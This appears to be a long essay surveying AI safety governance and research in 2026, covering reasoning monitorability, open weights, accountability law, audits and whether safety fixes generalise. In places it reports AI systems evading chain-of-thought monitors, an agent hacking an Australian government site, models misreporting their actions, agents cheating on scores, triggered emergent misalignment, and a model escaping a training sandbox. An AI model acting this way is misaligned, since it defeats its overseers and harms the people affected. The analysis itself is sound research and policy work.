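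The comparison is imperfect because a model can easily take a name into account without writing anything down, but it probably can't plan a long and complicated attack that way. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on tasks that require step-by-step work. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning to see whether they affected what followed, and found that how much the reasoning matters depends on the difficulty of the task. A monitor therefore has a better chance of catching an elaborate plot than a small act of sabotage, such as an AI research assistant choosing slightly bad settings for a safety experiment.

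Hidden intentions are also harder to test for than hidden bias. To test for bias, an auditor can change only the name on a résumé. The equivalent test for deception would change only whether the model believes someone is watching, which is difficult because models increasingly recognise tests. Hidden intentions are also harder to edit out of a model, because researchers can easily label examples by race or gender, but nobody has a large collection of examples in which a model is known to have a dangerous long-term aim.

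### How far to trust stated reasoning in 2026

Newer models trained to reason at length are more faithful than older ones, but still unreliable. Barez and colleagues describe tests in which researchers slipped an answer into the question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using this hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. However, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found similar failures without planted hints. When asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument for each answer.

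Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chain of thought, and about 22% relied on this reasoning to show how a model worked or that it was safe. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37). The papers date from April 2024 to June 2025, so practice may have improved since.

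OpenAI's own tests suggest that monitoring has become harder. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Under some adversarial conditions, the model could evade the company's monitors. OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by Gizmodo, describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Gizmodo also notes that OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called this form of oversight valuable but "fragile".

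OpenAI's findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence that the model can do this than that it is inclined to. The company found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text, and thinks the problem may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

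A drop in flagged cases is good news only if the monitors still work. Suppose an old model misbehaves 100 times in a million tasks, and monitors catch 90 cases and miss 10. If a new model misbehaves only 50 times in as many tasks, but monitors catch 30 cases and miss 20, flags have fallen while undetected misbehavior has doubled. OpenAI does not rely on flags alone, and it concludes that developers need ways to examine models beyond reading their reasoning.

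The design of future models could make this more urgent. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly so it can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning readable. A standard would help because a company that gives up a more efficient design on its own may fall behind competitors that don't.

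### The dispute over open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Publishing them lets anyone download, study, change and run the model. Karvonen and Marks needed this access, but it also lets people remove safeguards. Other researchers have used edits related to Karvonen and Marks's to stop models from refusing requests.

Open weights also provide only partial transparency. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) explains that developers often publish the weights without the training data. Outsiders can test the model for prejudice against a dialect, but can't check whether a filter removed that dialect from the data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that the benefits of openness depend on how much a developer shares.

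In July 2026 a group of companies argued for openness in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which had more than 270 signatories by early August. The letter argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure and concentrates control of critical technology. Many of the signatories would profit from cheap open models or from selling the chips and services that run them, but OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, also signed.

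The argument about scrutiny has some support. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, finished its assessment 22 days later. It found the model's hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. AISI reached the same conclusion on short tasks and rated the model slightly lower on long ones. Neither body needed Z.ai's permission to test it. Open models can also help defenders. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, a technology executive says that Hugging Face used open models against OpenAI's rogue agents because it had no access to sufficiently capable closed ones.

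Still, much of this scrutiny doesn't require publication, because a developer can let vetted outsiders examine a closed model. Such access is a weaker answer to the argument about power, since the developer would still decide who gets it and could withdraw it. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an *MIT Technology Review* article. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, goes further and calls open models the one thing that allows activists to fight authoritarianism. That is an exaggeration, but dissidents have good reason to prefer a model that no company or government can switch off.

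The same feature is also the main danger. The developer of a closed model can screen requests, close accounts and correct faults for every user at once, much as Cruise updated all 950 of its cars. Nobody can do this for downloaded copies, and the Microsoft letter concedes that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

This matters more as open models improve. AISI estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in hacking. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. If it stays at 4 to 7 months, an open model could match GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities between January and April 2027. Z.ai may be moving faster. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, by Z.ai's own figures, the company's next model, GLM-5.3, beat GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed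 it at developing attacks. Z.ai at first limited access to selected security partners, but by late September Anthropic was warning that anyone could download the model and that this posed a major risk of cyberattacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it too has a commercial interest in the dispute.

In biology, the gap between open and closed models was already small in 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Other open models, including DeepSeek's, did about as well.

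Supporters of openness can also use that result to argue that one more model adds little danger if similar models are already available. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this added danger "marginal risk" and describes measuring it as one possible way to assess a release, but warns that small increases can add up. If each of ten releases is 5% riskier than the one before, the last is 63% riskier than the starting point. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

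Anthropic replied to the letter that it does not want to ban open weights, but doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years. This is a strong reason to treat biological and software risks differently. Nobody can distribute a new vaccine within days, but software companies can often fix a flaw that soon after learning about it, so wide access to a model that finds flaws may do more good than harm if they act quickly.

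*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers release models in tiers based on concrete safety tests and hold back those that fail. The tests would have to cover what a model can do after someone has retrained it to ignore its safeguards, because developers can't take the weights back once they've published them.

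## Accountability, before and after harm

Knowing that a model is dangerous or unfair helps little unless someone can make its developer respond. Researchers in AI ethics have long demanded accountability for this reason. Critch rated work on accountability eight out of ten for helpfulness to existential safety, two points above fairness.

Courts and parliaments can usually hold someone to account for ordinary harms, though often years late. After a catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue, or nothing left to pay with, so duties that apply before any harm occurs matter much more. The duties that US states and the White House adopted in 2026 are a start, but they would have done little about an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June of that year.

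### What accountability requires

In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these parts are necessary. A company that publishes a safety report isn't accountable for it if nobody has the right to question the company, and a regulator that can ask questions but not impose penalties depends on the company's goodwill.

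Accountability also requires knowing who acted, which is difficult when many people share a decision. Suppose a bank's lending software wrongly rejects thousands of applicants. The firm that sold the data never saw the software. The engineers met the bank's accuracy target, the manager who bought the software relied on their tests, and the loan officer followed the score. Each of them can truthfully say the harm would not have happened without the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers make it worse, because people blame the machine, treat bugs as inevitable and let software companies disclaim liability for their products. Machine learning gives developers another excuse, since they often can't predict what a system will learn.

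Sometimes the blame falls on the person closest to the harm. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. For example, the driver of Uber's test car in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided that Uber had committed no crime.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Accountability can fail even in a wealthy democracy with independent courts and a free press. The Dutch tax authority pays parents childcare benefit in advance and reclaims any overpayment. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and an official manually checked the highest-scoring ones. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official got no explanation of why the model had picked an application.

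One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection regulator found in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory, since the right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, not nationality. Such an input can also make a model's bias grow. If officials check foreigners more often, they will find more of foreigners' mistakes, and a model trained on the results will rate foreigners as even riskier.

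A high score led only to a check, but the penalty for failing that check ruined families. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and the authority took the law to mean that anyone who could not prove they had paid their full share was entitled to none of the benefit. A parent with a few hundred euros unaccounted for could therefore owe tens of thousands. The authority also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. Some lost their homes, and many marriages broke up.

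Human investigators did some of the worst damage without using the model. In 2014 a fraud team that suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven stopped the benefits of about 300 parents who used it, many of them of Turkish descent. The team did not first establish what each parent had done.

The parents could turn to several institutions, but nearly all of these failed to help them. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The National Ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case in 2017 and recommended compensation, but could not order it. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the advice aside, and parliament did not learn of it until 2020. Parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had largely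 blacked out. Two persistent members of parliament and reporters from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws finally uncovered what had happened.

The parliamentary committee report *Unprecedented Injustice*, published in December 2020, blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament itself. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, but his party won the election that March and he stayed in office until 2024. Prosecutors declined to charge the tax authority because Dutch law largely protects state bodies from prosecution. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million, but this only moved money from one part of the state to another. The state has since accepted about 40,000 parents as victims and owes each of them at least €30,000, but many have waited years for full compensation.

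Unfairness, secrecy and the lack of redress made one another worse. The authority's methods singled out people who often had little money and few connections, and so were less able to fight back. They could not rebut accusations that officials refused to show them. Because their appeals failed, the authority's records showed success against fraud instead of mistakes, so managers saw little reason to reconsider whom they were checking.

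The parents needed a court or an official with the power and willingness to overrule the tax authority. A fairer model would not have been enough. Removing nationality from it would have changed which parents the tax authority checked, but a parent with a missing receipt would still have had to repay a whole year's benefit.

### Why compensation cannot deter a catastrophe

The Dutch state could at least stop, apologise and pay. Legal liability likewise makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives the company a reason to prevent it. This works only if victims can sue and the company can pay. Uber, for example, took less than two weeks to settle with the family of the woman its car had killed.

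A company can't pay for damage that exceeds what it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a system that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. Its owners would expect to save money by not spending $20 billion on a safety measure, even if the measure removed the danger completely. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

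Something similar happened after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. TEPCO, the plant's owner, had unlimited liability under Japanese law, but its compulsory insurance covered only ¥120 billion. Compensation has reached trillions of yen, and the government had to rescue TEPCO so that it could keep paying.

Extinction would leave no victims to bring a claim and no courts to hear it. The owners of the AI company responsible would also die, which gives them some reason to be careful. But they would receive much of the profit from taking the risk, while almost all of the dead would be other people.

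### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. He argued that courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused enormous harm.

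One of his examples is an AI system that has to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. They could sue for their injuries under ordinary rules. But the case would also show that the developer had released a system that would deceive people to complete a task, and was lucky to learn this when so little was at stake.

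In simplified form, the extra damages in each case would be:

*D* = *pL*/*n*

Here *L* is the cost of the catastrophe, *p* is the probability of it that the developer imposed on everyone, and *n* is the average number of successful near-miss lawsuits that the same danger would produce. US agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so killing eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that has an expected cost of $80 billion. If the danger would lead to ten near-miss cases, the developer should pay an extra $8 billion in each. Weil's own formula also adjusts for how well the precautions that prevent the small accidents would prevent the catastrophe.

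Weil would also make developers strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and would require developers to carry insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to demand precautions before a release.

The weakest part of the plan is *p*, since nobody knows how to measure it. If one expert witness puts the risk at one in a million and another puts it at one in ten thousand, their estimates imply damages of $8 billion and $800 billion. But leaving the risk out of the calculation amounts to guessing that it is zero, which is probably a worse guess.

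American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A court that gave the trial participants $1 million could therefore add perhaps $9 million, a tiny fraction of $8 billion. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement, but it couldn't overrule the Supreme Court on the Constitution.

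The plan would also do nothing about a catastrophe with no near miss before it, which could happen if a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to do great harm. A developer facing an $8 billion penalty for a near miss has a strong reason to hide it, so Weil's proposal works best when someone outside the company can find out what its systems have done.

### Independent audits

Illinois SB 315 is the most demanding attempt so far to give outsiders that access. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Its main duties, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an independent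 auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit checks only compliance with the law, which mostly means that the developer has written the required documents and followed its own framework. A company with a lax framework could pass. The law also defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading control. That definition excludes a biased hiring tool, no matter how many people the tool rejects.

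The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, and can replace a strict one the following year. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested the effect of this arrangement in an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Some factories hired their own pollution auditors as usual. Others got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories they inspected later polluted less.

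New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) overlooks when it calls the Illinois law the only AI law in the US that requires a third-party audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published audits, partly because employers could decide for themselves whether the city's law covered their software.

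Federal lawmakers are considering a remedy for developers choosing their own auditors. DLA Piper reports that a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. California has taken a smaller step with a new law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), that sets up a public registry of auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. They may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and they must say what they were unable to examine.

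AB 1405 has the advantage of applying to audits under any state law, so the same rules could cover checking an AI system for racial bias and checking whether it helps with biological weapons. It doesn't require anyone to have an audit, but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she considers California's framework a first step towards a system with more required audits.

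### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the process.

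The accord is more specific than many voluntary pledges. In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies promise controls to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The text also says that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

But the companies will answer mainly to themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Business Standard notes that it is not a new law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the auditors' findings go to a committee of the company's own board. The committee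 is supposed to ensure that the company fixes any problems the auditors find, so it could act as a forum of a kind. However, its members' legal duties are mainly to the company and its shareholders, and the people a model might harm have no seat on it.

### OpenAI's late disclosure in Australia

On 19 June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent had to research public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government later released. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, the agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It read internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

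The direct damage was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor". The delay in reporting the incident was more serious.

| Period | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not recorded the breach |
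| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew, but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The agency had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office did not know |

OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the delay had been a mistake and that it was better to share partial information early.

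A legal deadline could have shortened the 29 days. Illinois will require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. A 72-hour deadline that covered the Medicare breach would have required OpenAI to report it by about 15 August. The Illinois law probably would not have covered the breach, even if it had happened there after the law took effect. The law defines a critical safety incident as one involving death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, and the breach appears to involve none of these.

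No reporting deadline would have helped with the first 54 days, because the deadline runs only from when the developer learns of the incident, and a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. OpenAI found this one by reviewing billions of test and training runs, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. Reporting rules therefore need to come with a duty to monitor systems and keep records, including for models that only the developer's staff use. Illinois partly does this by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

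The penalties are also small. Illinois can fine a large developer at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and victims can't sue under the law. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on its search for past incidents. The maximum first fine would cover less than two days of that, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine.

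| Duty | Harms it mainly addresses | Likely effect in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Present | Small: Australia might recover the cost of its response |
| Weil's punitive damages | Catastrophic | Uncertain: a court would have to link the breach to a much larger danger |
| Illinois audits | Catastrophic | Some: an auditor might have found weak monitoring of internal agents |
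| Illinois incident reports | Catastrophic | Probably none: the breach was not serious enough |
| California's auditor registry | Both | None unless another law required an audit |
| White House accord | Catastrophic, and present harms from hacking | Some: better monitoring, but no duty to tell Australia |
| Reports of any unauthorised access | Both | Notice almost four weeks earlier |

No US measure described here imposes the broad reporting duty in the last row. Such a duty would help present victims close the gap in their defences and show regulators a pattern of small failures before a large one. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this.

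The main drawback of such a duty is that an agency could receive more minor reports than it can read. Australia's handling of a single email adds to that concern. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

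Governments may also want to keep incidents quiet. While Australian officials were still investigating, the head of information security at the agency that runs the website wrote in an email that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, and the emails came out in November only because a senator had asked for them. Illinois has exempted its incident reports from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2029.

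## Whether work on today's systems helps with more capable ones

Critch and Krueger warned that a safety method that works on current systems but fails on stronger ones could give developers a false sense of security. Developers now face this problem every few months, because the methods they used on their last model may not work on the new one.

The results so far are mixed. Researchers have fixed known faults in one model and then repeated the fix on a somewhat larger one. They have had much less success showing that a model will behave well in untested situations, and some newer models have behaved worse than the ones they were meant to replace.

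### How narrow training spreads

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. Afterwards, about 20% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful or hostile, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans, while the original model gave almost no such answers. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the examples asked for the same insecure code for a security class, so the code alone did not explain the change.

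Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Companies often give a finished model extra training for a narrow purpose, and a test of that purpose alone could miss the damage. In one version of the experiment, the examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. The model then answered the unrelated questions normally unless they included the trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong.

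Good behaviour can spread too. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to undo most of the damage in a model that had become misaligned this way.

The damage is also partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. They found that a model's internal activations on a question, recorded before the harmful training, could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers might eventually use this to decide where to look for side effects, but preventing them looks harder. The team tried different training schedules and found no good way for a model to learn the narrow task equally well and stay better aligned elsewhere.

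### Training models not to scheme

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as lying about completed work, secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a short set of principles against such behaviour before acting. In tests across more than 180 situations that differed from the training examples, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

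Covert actions fell roughly thirtyfold on unfamiliar tests, which is good evidence that the training had a broad effect. However, the trained models wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The researchers showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model acts covertly 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate is about 5%. If training only raises that share to 95%, the measured rate falls to 0.6%, but the model still acts covertly 10% of the time in real use.

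More capable models will probably be better at recognising tests, so this problem is likely to grow. A method could appear to work better with each new model even if its effect on real behaviour stayed the same or shrank.

### Repairing ten failures automatically

The most encouraging evidence comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which used AI agents to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, social bias, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing their results.

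The study scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on a benchmark:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For example, raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. The study also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or skill at following instructions.

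For all ten faults, the top method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Results on a varied set of tests are therefore a much better guide to whether a repair will generalise than a high score on a single test.

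The range of sizes is still modest. The original models had roughly two to seven billion weights, and even the enlarged versions were small compared with leading commercial models. The researchers also applied each method afresh to the larger model, which shows that the method carried over. They did not test whether the repair would last through extensive further training on other tasks, which is one of the main ways companies make models more capable.

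In an early experiment closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best result used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on a test of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet had been optimising for that test, so the score is weaker evidence about untested situations than the results for the small models are.

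Fixes may not need to last if developers can cheaply make new ones for each model. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, within an average of about six and a half hours. The comparison was unfair to the humans, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck.

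The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a better score by chance. None of the methods chosen for the final results involved cheating, but the researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

A bigger limitation is that the agents can only fix faults they can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that much of alignment research involves vague tasks that people find hard to check. It mainly warns that agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. If the research clearly failed, the developer would know not to rely on the next model, but an unnoticed error could leave the developer wrongly confident. This is the false security that Critch and Krueger described,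 and AI could produce it faster and on a larger scale.

### A newer model that behaved worse

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond its assigned task without permission, and it did not always report its actions accurately.

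GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in at least one respect. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. OpenAI wanted a more persistent model, but persistence is dangerous in a model that doesn't stop to ask when it should. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying there was a trade-off for anything involving safety and alignment.

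The case is weak evidence against any particular training method, because OpenAI may have changed many things between the two models. But it shows that a company can't assume a new model will keep its predecessor's good behaviour, and that tests can catch a decline before release.

Tests can also give conflicting results on whether a model has improved. GPT-6 Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's follow-up to the Hugging Face attack. But Mint reports that AISI found it more likely than its predecessor to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which involve tampering with software that others will install. AISI's attacks were simulated and the two tests measured different things, but a developer who ran only the first would have concluded that the newer model was much safer.

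Monitoring seems to have improved faster. On 20 September, an OpenAI model that was supposed to train without internet access got around the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. In July, OpenAI had taken more than a week to realise that its agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack. A monitor that checks for forbidden internet connections can work on a new model even if that model makes them for different reasons, although a more capable model may be better at hiding the connections.

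### Safety that comes with capability

Some kinds of safety improve as models become more capable, even if nobody works on them specifically. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which. They combined 26 chat models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using a statistical method that finds the main way the models differ. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

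A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Safe behaviour it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
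| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests disguised by users | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding prejudice when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

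By comparison, the correlation between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two main US college entrance exams, is 81.5%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore ranked these models almost as a test of general ability would have. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for a company presenting higher scores on such benchmarks as progress on safety. About half of the benchmarks they examined also tracked general ability.

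The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Companies that train more capable models may also spend more on safety, which could explain some of the positive correlations. A property that improves with capability can still be important. The result mainly suggests that researchers can expect some problems to shrink as models become more capable, while others, including most of the bias measured here, need deliberate work.

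Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to safety research. MT-Bench measures whether people like a chatbot's answers, but alignment theorists worry much more about rare cases in which a powerful system pursues something nobody wants. Ren and colleagues say that if those cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks do not capture them properly. This shortcoming is a good reason to build better tests, but it doesn't show that the worry is mistaken.

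### Critch's ranking of research areas

Critch drew a similar distinction in his 2020 post, four years before the safetywashing study. He rated ten areas of research by how much new work in them would help existential safety. In these ratings, which he called entirely subjective, he accounted for the likelihood that other people would use the results for unrelated or harmful purposes. He also rated how neglected each area was, meaning how far its technical progress fell short of what he thought was needed, and forecast how neglected it would be in 2030.

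| Area | What researchers study | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | Teaching systems what people want | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Multi-agent learning | Training systems that interact with each other | 2/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of decision-making agents | 3/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
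| Side effects | Avoiding unintended harm | 4/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | 6/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice | Using algorithms for group decisions | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Interpretability | Making systems' reasoning understandable | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | Holding people responsible for what systems do | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

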